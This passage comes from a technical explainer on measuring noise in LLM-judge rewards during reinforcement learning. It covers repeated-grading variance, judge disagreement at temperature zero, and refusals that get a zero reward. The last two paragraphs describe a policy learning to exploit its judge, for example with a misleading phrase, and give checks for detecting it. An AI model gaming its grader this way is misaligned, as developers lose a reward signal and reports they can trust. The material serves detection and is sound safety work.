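A judge whose scores vary widely within a group can still be a poor source of reward, because random errors alone can keep the ACR at zero. To measure this noise, a developer can grade the same answers twice and compare the variation between gradings with the within-group spread. If repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.010 and the within-group standard deviation is 0.012, noise makes up about 69% of the variance in the rewards.

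Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which should remove random sampling, doesn't always remove this noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each prompt twice to 25 judges, all but one at temperature zero. The two decisions agreed 63% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge and task. Agreement was often lowest when the judge rated the coherence of a text from 1 to 5. A judge that changes its rating on 37% of repeated prompts would seldom produce a dead group, even if all eight answers were equally good.

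The software around the judge can affect noise as much as the model does. On the coherence task, Claude Haiku 4.5's repeated judgments matched 99.8% of the time through a direct connection. The rate fell to 68.4% when an agent program sent the same items in batches of fifty. Developers should therefore measure noise in the setup they use for training.

Refusals and unreadable replies can also create large differences in reward within a group, unrelated to the answers' quality, if the training program gives them a reward of 0. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two medical passages was more relevant, 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies that their program could not read. Counting refusals and unreadable replies separately from No verdicts makes the problem visible.

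A policy that has learned to exploit the judge is the hardest case to notice, because its rewards still vary and the log looks normal. von Csefalvay recommends tracking the correlation between reward and length, and comparing the rewards of answers cut off at the length limit with those of complete answers. These checks can catch simple exploits, but not a phrase that misleads the judge without changing the answer's length.

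Testing for exploitation requires trusted grades for a sample of live groups as well as dead ones. These grades can be used to measure how often the training judge scores a good response above a bad one from the same group, counting each tie as half. If this rate falls from 75% to 55% while the average reward rises, the policy is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors, even if no group is dead.
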